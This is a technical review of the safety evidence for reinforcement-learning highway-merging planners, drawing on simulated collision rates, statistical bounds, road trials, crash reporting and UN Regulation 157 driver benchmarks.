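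*What Did My Car Say?* (2024) found that the difficulty and potential harm of a driving scene affected people's comfort and willingness to rely on the car more when explanations contained a few errors than when they were accurate. The scene no longer had this stronger effect when explanations contained many errors, probably because people were reacting to the errors themselves. A dense merge is both difficult and potentially harmful, so one wrong detail, such as naming the blue car instead of the green one, may reduce trust in a good planner more there than on an empty road.

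## Collision rates in simulated merging

Trust in a merging planner is justified only if it rarely crashes, and nearly all the evidence on crash rates comes from simulators. The results depend heavily on the surrounding traffic. Planners that almost never crashed in familiar traffic crashed in 3 to 90 per cent of test runs after researchers changed the road or the other drivers' behaviour.

### Familiar traffic

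Li and colleagues tested their merging planner, which keeps an expected safety cost under a limit, on a ramp that starts 80 metres before a 70-metre merging zone. The other cars start at 17 to 27 metres per second and follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula that slows a car as the gap ahead of it shrinks. The researchers trained the planner in medium traffic, then ran 400 test episodes at each of three densities. An episode counts as a success if the car reaches its goal without a collision and its total safety cost stays below 0.5. These are the success rates, with the approximate number of collisions in brackets:

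| Planner | Dense | Medium | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' planner | 99.0% (1) | 99.5% (2) | 99.3% (2) |
| PPO | 99.5% (1) | 97.7% (7) | 99.2% (3) |
| Deep Q-learning | 87.0% (5) | 94.3% (2) | 99.0% (2) |
| Conventional trajectory search | 98.5% (5) | 99.0% (4) | 97.3% (11) |

In dense traffic, ordinary PPO did as well as the new planner. In medium traffic, PPO had seven collisions and the new planner had two, but the difference could be due to chance. If both planners were equally likely to crash, nine collisions would split at least that unevenly about 18 per cent of the time. Deep Q-learning failed in 52 episodes in dense traffic but crashed in only five, so most of its failures were risky or incomplete merges.

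It is not certain how dense the dense traffic was. The paper gives the starting distance between two cars as

$$d=d_s+\rho v$$

where $d_s$ is a fixed safety distance, *v* is the speed of the car behind, and ρ lies between 0.5 and 1. Denser traffic has a higher ρ, which would make the gaps longer. The planners took longer to merge in the traffic labelled dense, so the formula is probably misprinted. Either way, a car travelling at 22 metres per second starts at least 11 metres behind the next one. Some gaps in Bouton and colleagues' slow traffic were under 2 metres, and their policies crashed in 0.6 to 2 per cent of merges.

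### A new road layout

A planner may learn the shape of the road it trains on as well as how to judge traffic. In *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues (2026) tested this by training planners at junctions without traffic lights and then having them merge onto a highway with no further training.

They compared three planners. The first uses model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best steering and acceleration for the next few moments, carries out the first step and calculates again. A hand-written rule makes it brake to a stop if it predicts a collision too soon. The second adds a policy trained with PPO, which chooses the speed that the controller aims for. In the third, PPO controls the steering and acceleration directly. Each planner attempted 1,000 merges at each level of difficulty:

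| Other cars at the start | Control alone, collisions | Control with learned speed, collisions | PPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | Left the road every time |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | Left the road every time |
| 4 | 12.2% | 16.7% | Left the road every time |

The collision rate rose from zero with two cars to one in every six to eight merges with four, so a collision-free result at one traffic density is a poor guide to results at another. Only PPO left the road, and it did so within the first few steps because its steering suited a different road. This happened before it had to judge a gap, so the test provides no evidence of how it would have merged.

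The learned speed lowered the collision rate at junctions from 23.1 to 18.2 per cent across all three levels of difficulty. But in the hardest merges it raised the rate by 4.5 percentage points, a difference too large to put down to chance with 1,000 merges each. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the policy's speed changes, learned for traffic crossing from several directions, interfered with the timing of the merge. The controller had learned nothing from the junctions, so it had no such speed changes to carry over.

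### Drivers who do not react

Familiar traffic usually brakes for the ego vehicle. Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They first trained nine cars together, treating the merge as a potential game. In such a game, any change in one driver's expected reward $J_i$ from changing its own policy equals the change in a single function Φ that covers all the drivers:

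$$\Delta J_i=\Delta\Phi$$

Here Δ stands for the change when driver *i* switches to another policy and everyone else keeps theirs. If braking earlier raises one driver's expected reward by 2, Φ also rises by 2. Training can therefore work by increasing Φ, and in theory it then settles at a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies where no driver gains by being the only one to switch.

For comparison, Yan and Liu trained an ego vehicle by itself among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. They trained each planner five times and averaged the collisions:

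| Other drivers | Cars trained together | Ego vehicle trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Running the jointly trained policy | 0 in 500 | 0 in 500 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0 in 500 | 0 in 500 |
| Constant speed, never reacting | 15.4 in 500 | 15.6 in 500 |
| Recorded traffic on Interstate 80 | 0 in 100 | 3.6 in 100 |

Both planners crashed in about 3 per cent of merges among drivers who held their speed. Joint training made no difference to safety there, with 77 collisions against 78 over the five training runs, even though the jointly trained car averaged only 1.8 metres per second in this traffic. The theory concerns the behaviour that training settles on, and it assumes that every driver is playing the game, which a distracted driver who never brakes is not doing.

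Joint training looked better in the recorded traffic, with no collisions over the five training runs compared with 18 without it. The human drivers in the recordings had no collisions either, but crashes are so rare that 100 recorded merges would almost never contain one, so this result can't show that the planner is as safe as a person.

### Forced cut-ins

Other drivers also create danger in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026), where some nearby cars force their way into the ego vehicle's lane. The planner contains up to 11 Q-networks. A short table of rules checks whether each neighbouring car leaves enough room to brake, and if one network's action fails this check, another network selects a different one. Traffic in the CARLA simulator starts at 5 to 6 metres per second, the ego vehicle's speed limit is 10, and the planner receives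 the exact position of every car.

For the ordinary merging test, the researchers ran each method in ten sets of 100 episodes. They also tested merging with forced cut-ins:

| Method | No collision, ordinary traffic | No collision, forced cut-ins | Merged, forced cut-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| New planner | 100% | 95.4% | 94.2% |
| One network, best action that passes a safety check | 100% | 89.7% | 95.6% |
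| Car-following rule overrides unsafe actions | 48.2% | 85.3% | 93.8% |
| Q-learning with a cost limit | 57.1% | 48.7% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 97.3% | 62.0% | 73.7% |

In four of the five rows, the last column is higher than the one before it, so some cars must have merged and also crashed. The merging "success rate" therefore means something different here than in Li and colleagues' study, where a crash always counts as a failure. The third method also crashed far more often in ordinary traffic than with cut-ins, which is hard to explain unless the two tests differed in other ways or the method's training was very unstable.

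The new planner crashed in 7.1 per cent of episodes with cut-ins on a two-lane road and 13.4 per cent on a wider road. It had no collisions on either road without cut-ins. The paper's conclusion calls the planner collision-free in both training and deployment, but this is true only of the tests without cut-ins.

Cut-ins were also fairly uncommon. The probability of a cut-in was one in nine for an aggressive driver, one in 27 for a cautious one and zero for a normal one. With equal numbers of each, about 5 per cent of the drivers who came close enough would have cut in. If the ego vehicle passed five such drivers per episode, 22 per cent of episodes would contain a cut-in. A collision rate of 13.4 per cent would then mean a crash in about 60 per cent of the episodes with a cut-in.

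### Traffic that changes during the test

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield that becomes stricter as traffic gets denser and as the car uses up a fixed allowance of risk. The same Q-network drove with and without it, so any real difference must come from the shield. These are the collision rates for merging:

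| Changes in the traffic | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.05% |
| Mild | 12.3% | 0.8% |
| Moderate | 19.9% | 1.9% |
| Strong | 2.5% | 2.0% |

On average, the shield lowered the collision rate from 11.2 to 1.2 per cent. With strong changes, however, the unshielded network had its lowest collision rate, and the shield made almost no difference.

The published figures may contain a mistake. Without the shield, the paper gives collision rates of 0.1231 and 0.1992 for mild and moderate changes, and smallest distances to other cars of 12.31 and 19.92 metres, with the same standard deviations as the collision rates. Under strong changes, the distance is 25.41 metres and the collision rate is 0.0254, so the true rate may have been 25.4 per cent. At least one of the tables probably contains copied numbers. The large benefit of the shield in the first three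 rows is plausible, but someone should rerun the tests before relying on its exact size.

### Trained adversaries in 2020

*Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared a hand-written rule that changes lane when the gaps are long enough with a deep Q-network that decides when to begin. The car had 30 seconds and 300 metres to move left among three others. When the starting distances between cars came from recordings made in Ann Arbor, Michigan, both methods succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time.

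The researchers then trained the three other cars to obstruct the lane change, penalising them for breaking traffic rules. They trained 100 sets of opponents against each planner. The Q-network, which had succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time in normal traffic, crashed in 90.6 per cent of runs. The rule-based planner avoided a crash in most runs but changed lane in only 7.1 per cent of them, because the other cars boxed it in.

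Such coordinated opposition is very unlikely on a real road, so the 90.6 per cent figure does not estimate everyday risk. It does show that a success rate in normal traffic is a poor guide to the worst case. The Q-network had also trained for only about 500 episodes, and might have performed better with more varied training.

### Self-play at scale

Developers can make the training traffic more varied through self-play, in which the other cars run the same policy as the ego vehicle. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* does this in a fast simulator called Gigaflow, with rewards randomised so that some drivers try hard to avoid collisions and others hardly care. The paper reports more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting both collisions and driving off the road.

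Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, 2026) tried to build a system similar to Gigaflow for the Estonian city of Tartu. They trained on a map with 436 kilometres of lanes, placing 32 vehicles at a time in an area 200 metres across. Their better-driving network had 638,000 parameters, about a tenth of Gigaflow's, and trained on 57 years of simulated driving. They tested it in CARLA among cars it had not trained with. Its driving scores on three sets of routes were 17 to 29 out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow.

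Collisions explain little of that difference. The Tartu network hit other vehicles about as often as Gigaflow did, and lost most of its points on red lights, stop signs and wrong turnings. The researchers watched 110 of its red-light violations. In about 84 per cent, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, which CARLA penalises and the training simulator did not. In the other 16 per cent, the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, because the training reward only penalised crossing the line in its own lane. A merging policy could similarly exploit a badly drawn ramp boundary.

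Self-play may also teach a policy to rely on other cars giving way, because in training those cars have learned to avoid crashes too. Some of the Tartu results fit that concern. In 14 per cent of the stop-sign violations that the researchers watched, the car drove on and created a dangerous situation. Two of its 15 collisions with vehicles came from failing to yield at a four-way stop. Five of the 15 were side-swipes, which a misjudged lane change can cause. In other runs, the car pulled out to pass another, met an oncoming car, and both stopped permanently, which is another case of the freezing robot problem.

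Gigaflow's results also depend on which other vehicles are in the simulation. On two of the three sets of CARLA routes, its figures for collisions with other vehicles were 0.07 and 0.08, and on the third it had none. If these are rates per kilometre, as is usual for CARLA, it collided with a vehicle about once every 13 kilometres on the first two sets. That is some 200,000 times as often as incidents occurred in self-play. CARLA's cars sometimes cause crashes, and its routes contain staged hazards, so not every collision was the policy's fault. But the figure of 3 million kilometres between incidents comes from traffic made up of copies of the policy, which does not exist on real roads.

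In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) criticise Gigaflow's training on similar grounds, because it used variants of a few artificial maps and the only things on the road besides copies of the policy were stationary obstacles. Their simulator mostly uses maps of real places and adds roadworks, crashed vehicles and road users that follow fixed rules, including pedestrians who step into the road. They report that one policy, trained without any human driving data, ranked first on a standard set of nuPlan scenes and on InterPlan, a benchmark of rare interactions. Those rankings cover driving in general and don't give a collision rate for merging.

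Bench2Drive, a set of short closed-loop routes in CARLA, scores merging separately. Several planners from 2025 and 2026 complete only about 30 to 43 per cent of its merging routes. A route counts as complete only if the car finishes in time and commits no infraction, so the failures include timeouts and rule violations as well as collisions. The completion rates therefore can't be compared directly with a collision-free rate of 99 per cent from a simulator built for one ramp.

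### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a planner crashes with probability *p* in each merge. The chance that it completes *n* independent merges without a crash is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which so much luck would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 500 merges the bound is 0.6 per cent. Yan and Liu's planner, with no collisions in 500 merges among reactive drivers, could therefore still crash once in 167. The same calculation applies to the other clean records:

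| Test | Merges without a collision | 95% upper bound | Equivalent to one crash in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Liu, recorded traffic | 100 | 3.0% | 34 |
| Yan and Liu, reactive drivers | 500 | 0.6% | 167 |
| Rahmani and colleagues, two other cars | 1,000 | 0.3% | 334 |
| Yan and colleagues, ordinary merging | 1,000 | 0.3% | 334 |

Yan and Liu's five training runs total 2,500 merges among each kind of reactive driver. Pooling the runs would lower the bound on the collision rate to 0.12 per cent for their training method on average. The bound for each of the five policies would stay the same, and an engineer can install only one policy in a car.

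The bound also assumes that the test merges are a random sample of the merges to which it is applied. Rahmani and colleagues' results show that merges with two other cars do not represent merges with four. Testing a million more merges with two other cars would not have revealed the 12 per cent collision rate with four.

Comparing two good planners takes even more runs. If one crashes in 0.5 per cent of merges and the other in 0.25 per cent, researchers need about 9,400 merges with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 400 merges each, they should expect about two crashes from the first planner and one from the second. Running thousands of merges takes little computing time in simulators this simple, so researchers have little reason to stop at a few hundred.

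### Human drivers as a yardstick

Chen and colleagues cite US figures for 2018 that work out to one police-reported crash per 480,000 miles (about 770,000 kilometres) and one fatal crash per 155 million kilometres. These figures cover all driving, so comparing them with merging collision rates requires some assumptions.

If a merge covers 300 metres, the 770,000 kilometres that people drive per reported crash equal the length of about 2.6 million merges. Merging is surely more dangerous than cruising. If it is 100 times as dangerous per kilometre as average driving, people have one reported crash in about 26,000 merges. A planner that crashes in 0.5 per cent of merges, or one in 200, crashes about 130 times as often. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a planner at least matches the human rate, researchers would need about 77,000 merges in a row without a crash. If merging were only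 as dangerous as average driving, they would need 7.7 million.

The human figure understates how often people crash, for two reasons. Drivers don't report every minor collision to the police, whereas a simulator records every contact. Many crashes also involve two or more vehicles, so each car is in a crash more often than once per 770,000 kilometres. Correcting for both might make the human rate several times higher, which would still leave a wide gap. However, the simulated tests are deliberately hard, and nobody knows how often people would crash in them.

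Yan and colleagues had ten people drive the two-lane scenes in a moving driving simulator with a virtual-reality display. How safely they drove varied with traffic density. People take more risks when a crash can't hurt them, so a collision rate from a simulator probably overstates how often they would crash on a road.

Gigaflow averages 3 million kilometres between incidents, about four times the human figure. The comparison is misleading because human drivers share the road with drunk, tired and distracted people.

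### Readable and opaque planners in the same tests

Several of these experiments put a planner with readable rules and a learned one through the same traffic:

| Test | Readable planner | Learned planner |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions, Rahmani and colleagues | 23.1% collisions | 18.2% collisions, with learned speed |
| Hardest merges, Rahmani and colleagues | 12.2% collisions | 16.7% collisions, with learned speed |
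| Merging at three densities, Li and colleagues | 20 collisions in 1,200 | 5 collisions in 1,200 |
| Lane change against adversaries, Chen and colleagues | Mostly stuck, 7.1% completed | 90.6% collisions |

The learned planners were safer in the first and third tests, which used the kind of road they had trained on. The readable planners were safer in the second and fourth, where the road or the other drivers were new. This pattern probably has less to do with readability than with the fact that a hand-written rule doesn't depend on how traffic behaved in training. Four comparisons are too few to establish the pattern. In the test against adversaries, the rule's safety was of limited use because a planner also fails if it can't get the car out of the ramp lane.

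Li and colleagues' planner is partly readable, since a shield checks the network's choices for collisions. A version without the shield had the same number of collisions as the full planner at every density, though its average safety cost in dense traffic was 0.23 instead of 0.02. The shield evidently prevented risky situations, but the test was too small to show whether it prevented crashes. Tomashevskiy's results suggest a much larger effect on collisions, if the figures are right.

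None of these comparisons isolates the effect of readability, because a hand-written rule and a trained network differ in nearly every other way. Paleja and colleagues come closer, since they trained both decision trees and networks with the same kind of reinforcement learning. In ten runs each on the simulated Interstate 94, the best tree and one of the networks made no unsafe lane changes, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent for each.

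## Evidence from real vehicles and the standards they must meet

Published road tests of learned planners usually cover tens or hundreds of kilometres, much less than simulated tests. Most involve following other cars, turning and keeping to a route, and few include merging. They still expose problems that simulators miss.

### A safety wrapper around experimental planners

*Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes how the robotaxi developer Motional put experimental planners into real cars. The planner supplies a rough trajectory, which Lab2Car turns into limits on where the car may be at each moment, sideways and along the road. A conventional optimiser then finds a comfortable trajectory within those limits.

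One setting, "stay-behind", makes the car yield to anything predicted to cross its path. Another, "stay-ahead", uses the planner's own timing, so the car may go first if it is predicted to have enough room. In the 30-metre gap from earlier, stay-behind would probably make the car wait for the green driver to pass, even if the planner had chosen to merge ahead.

Heim and colleagues tried the wrapper on a planner trained with PPO, but only in simulation. Over 1,602 scenes based on recorded drives, this planner had 0.051 front collisions per scene when the software only tracked its trajectory, and 0.016 with stay-ahead. The car also made slower progress with stay-ahead, covering an average of 162 metres instead of 188, but that difference is too small to explain the two-thirds drop in collisions.

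Urban Driver, the learned planner that was tested in a real car, was trained to imitate human drivers. On a private track, Heim and colleagues staged eight scenes in which the car followed another and nine in which another car cut in. When the wrapper around the planner was set to ignore moving vehicles, the safety driver had to take over twice because the car did not stop for the vehicle ahead. When the wrapper took other vehicles into account, there were no takeovers for safety, and the car slowed or stopped successfully in all nine cut-ins and six of the eight following scenes. But the ride was uncomfortable, and after stopping, the planner repeatedly planned to stay in place, for reasons unrelated to the wrapper. The team therefore kept the car off public roads.

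A search-based planner drove on the Las Vegas Strip, in the pick-up and drop-off areas of casinos. It finds a path around stationary obstacles, while the wrapper yields to everything that moves. The planner needed no safety takeovers, but it drove only 641 metres in total, so this is weak evidence that it is safe.

An engineer can compare the planner's original trajectory with the one the car followed to see where the wrapper intervened. As with a shield, this comparison explains the correction but not the planner's original choice.

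### Larger differences on the road than in simulation

Motional later drove much further with *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a planner that combines search and learning. A tree search tries out sequences of speed changes and keeps up to 100 promising trajectories. A network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving then picks the most human-like one. The network was trained by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what people did instead of starting from one that an engineer wrote.

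The researchers dropped ordinary reinforcement learning before the road tests. They had trained a policy with PPO to guide the search, but it was too cautious. Using it to simulate futures also took more than half a second, and the car needed a new plan every tenth of a second. They also built their own version of Gigaflow, the self-play system from the previous section. It left the drivable area about 0.11 times per simulated scene, compared with 0.01 for most of the other planners, and its driving was jerky. Gigaflow's code was not public, so these problems may come from their version rather than the original.

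Four planners went on to public roads in Las Vegas:

| Planner | Front collisions per simulated run | Distance driven on the road | Distance per safety takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned choice among fixed trajectories | 0.05 | 103 km | 2.3 km |
| The same with a safety filter | 0.03 | 141 km | 10.9 km |
| Tree search alone | 0.04 | 186 km | 12.4 km |
| TreeIRL | 0.03 | 432 km | 28.8 km |

TreeIRL and the planner with the safety filter had the same collision rate in simulation, but TreeIRL drove 2.6 times as far between takeovers on the road. Some of that difference reflects the safety drivers' judgement. Tomov and colleagues re-simulated the takeovers and found that many would not have ended in a collision, so the rate of one takeover per 29 kilometres overstates how often the car would have crashed.

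None of TreeIRL's takeovers involved a car cutting in. A cut-in is a merge seen from the main lane, so this is some evidence that the planner can handle other vehicles merging in front of it. It isn't evidence that TreeIRL can merge safely itself, because the planner controls only the speed along a fixed path and never has to choose a gap.

### Reinforcement learning on real vehicles

*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled road comparison of a planner before and after reinforcement learning. In November 2026, the team used a van to test two versions of ReCogDrive, a planner that works from camera images. The first version had only learned to imitate human driving, while the second had then been trained by reinforcement learning on a simulator's driving score. The runs were paired, with the two versions in random order, and neither the safety driver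 nor the operator knew which version was driving. The van never finished its main route.

The main route was 144 metres long, with a left bend and a speed limit of 4 metres per second. The safety driver stopped all 12 drives in the first half of the bend. The reinforcement-learning version got further in all six pairs, averaging 51.6 metres instead of 41.2. If the two versions were equally good, this would happen only once in 64 tries. The reinforcement-learning version therefore did better in the van as well as in simulation, where the score rose from 0.861 to 0.904 on a scale that ends at 1. Despite that score, it could not get round a bend at 14 kilometres per hour in a van it had not trained on.

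Other policies have completed their routes in easier surroundings. *MILER* (2026) describes one trained with PPO that drove two vehicles three times each around a 3-kilometre test track without human intervention. By the same calculation as for clean merging records, 18 kilometres without an intervention are compatible with a true rate of up to one every 6 kilometres. The obstacles included trees, containers and construction barriers, which, unlike other drivers, cannot choose whether to make room.

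In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), the policy learned while driving a real car, and a person took over when it went wrong. Takeovers rose temporarily at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, but by 80,000 steps the car could complete its route alone. A merging policy trained this way would learn from real drivers' reactions instead of reactions generated by a formula. It would also have to learn from far fewer reactions, since Bouton and colleagues used three million training steps for one simulated ramp.

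Car makers have begun road trials too. Xiaomi's *DriveZero* (2026) presents DriveRL, a policy trained with PPO and without human demonstrations. Rule-based and replayed traffic does not respond to the ego vehicle as real drivers do, so for real roads Xiaomi used a version trained with copies of the policy controlling some of the surrounding cars. This change in training made little difference on nuPlan, where the reactive cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so a high score there would not show whether a planner can handle more natural reactions. Xiaomi's account of its road trials does not give the distance driven or the failure rate.

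DriveRL's critic keeps a separate value for each term of the reward, and engineers would need these values to draw reward bars. However, the reward multiplies six driving-quality scores together, so the bars could not cleanly separate those six.

*EponaX* (2026) reports 12 safety-related interventions in about 240 kilometres of driving with a learned planner in Shanghai, or 5 per 100 kilometres. The rate was 10.3 on one route and between 3.3 and 3.4 on the other three. About 80 per cent of all interventions had other causes, mainly traffic lights and departures from the navigation route. If the 12 safety-related interventions make up the remaining fifth, the safety driver intervened about 60 times, or once every 4 kilometres. *EponaX* counts choosing the wrong lane as a navigation error, so the figures do not show how often lane changes failed.

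"Real-world" results can also come from recordings. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) adapted a self-play planner to real sensor data and tested it on benchmarks built from recorded scenes. These tests check whether the planner can interpret real images, but no other driver responds to the car.

*DriveAnchor* (2026) reports results for merging itself, but from an internal closed-loop test rather than the road. After its developers adapted the planner to a reward, it passed 47.87 per cent of 750 merging cases, up from 46.67, and 42.14 per cent of 3,047 lane changes, up from 40.11. Across the whole test, about 8 per cent of cases switched between pass and fail. At that rate, about 61 merging cases would have switched, so the net gain of nine could easily be chance. The gain of 62 lane changes is too large to be easily explained by chance. A failed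 case need not be a crash, so these rates are weak evidence about safety.

None of these tests gives a failure rate for merges on real roads by a planner trained with reinforcement learning.

### Crash reports, recalls and operators' figures

Official records cover far more driving. Since 2021, a standing order of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Companies must report what each vehicle was doing before the crash, with "merging" and "changing lanes" as separate options, so anyone can count the reported crashes of each kind. But the reports don't include how many merges the fleet completed, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them. Ten merging crashes would be alarming after 1,000 merges and far less so after 10 million. The form also doesn't require companies to report how they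 trained their planners.

NHTSA's investigations and recalls describe particular faults in more detail. In October 2025, the agency opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software after reports that included lane changes into oncoming traffic. In early 2024, Waymo recalled its robotaxi software after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck while another vehicle was towing it at an angle. Waymo traced the collisions to a wrong prediction of how the truck would move. This explanation gives crash investigators a cause, and engineers could inspect the prediction, but it does not show whether reinforcement learning shaped the planner's response.

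Waymo also publishes crash rates per million miles and compares them with those of human drivers. Its analyses separate crashes by type, including sideways conflicts between vehicles, which would cover many lane-change crashes. However, the rates are still per mile, not per lane change or merge, and they describe the complete system, with its sensors, predictions, planner and safety checks. They can show that a robotaxi service is safer than human driving on the same roads, but not that its merging decisions are good.

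### The careful and competent driver

European approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems are set out in UN Regulation No. 157, which amendments have extended to speeds of up to 130 kilometres per hour and to lane changes. The system must avoid the crashes that a careful and competent driver could avoid. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) examines how competent and careful the two driver models that represent such a driver in Annex 3 really are.

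One of the models consists of a few fixed numbers. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver notices once that car has moved 0.375 metres sideways. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, or 7.6 metres per second squared.

Suppose the ego vehicle is closing on the other car at 5 metres per second. It gains 5.75 metres before the model driver brakes, 2.5 metres while the braking builds up and 0.5 metres after that. If the gap is more than about 8.8 metres when the driver notices, braking alone prevents the crash, and an automated car should prevent it too.

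Anyone can repeat this calculation, which makes the model a good benchmark for following and cut-ins. However, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety assessment for autonomous vehicles* that neither model works outside car-following, which rules out highway merging. The model driver only reacts to a car in front, while a merging driver has to choose a gap and when to enter it. A planner that stayed stopped on the ramp would also never need to brake for anyone, so a benchmark for merging has to penalise waiting too long as well as cutting in.

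### A reference driver for merging

Wang, Guo and colleagues propose CCDM2, a "careful and competent driver model" for highway merging. A reinforcement-learning policy, which they describe as interpretable, makes the decisions, and a controller with safety constraints carries them out. They report that the model was safer than human drivers in challenging merges.

CCDM2 is meant for testing cars rather than driving them. An authority would run it through the same merge as the car under test and compare the results, so the authority must be able to defend CCDM2's decisions if a manufacturer disputes them. If CCDM2 merged safely where the manufacturer's car crashed, the authority would need to show that the model's choice of gap was sound and that it had not simply learned how one simulator's drivers behave. With the braking model, the authority would have to justify five numbers. With a trained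 policy, it would also have to justify the reward and the simulated traffic, even if the final decision is readable.

The regulation requires what a careful and competent driver could do. A reference model that outperforms such a driver would implicitly raise that requirement, so being safer than human drivers is a drawback in a reference model, though it is an advantage in a planner.

### What a car must record

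Regulation No. 157 requires a data storage system that logs the times of events such as switching the driving system on or off, asking the driver to take over, and starting an emergency manoeuvre. The log is mainly meant to establish whether the person or the system was driving. Manufacturers must also document the system's functions and control strategy for the approval authority, but this documentation does not have to explain why the system made a particular manoeuvre.

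The UN's later work on rules for automated driving in general relies on monitoring cars in use and on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the whole system is safe enough. A developer could use the tests described earlier as part of that evidence, for instance by showing that deleting the green car from the input changes the decision to wait.

After a crash, an investigator would want to run that test on the merge that went wrong. The log under Regulation No. 157 includes the software version, which is needed to rerun the planner, but it does not have to include the camera images or the positions of the surrounding cars.
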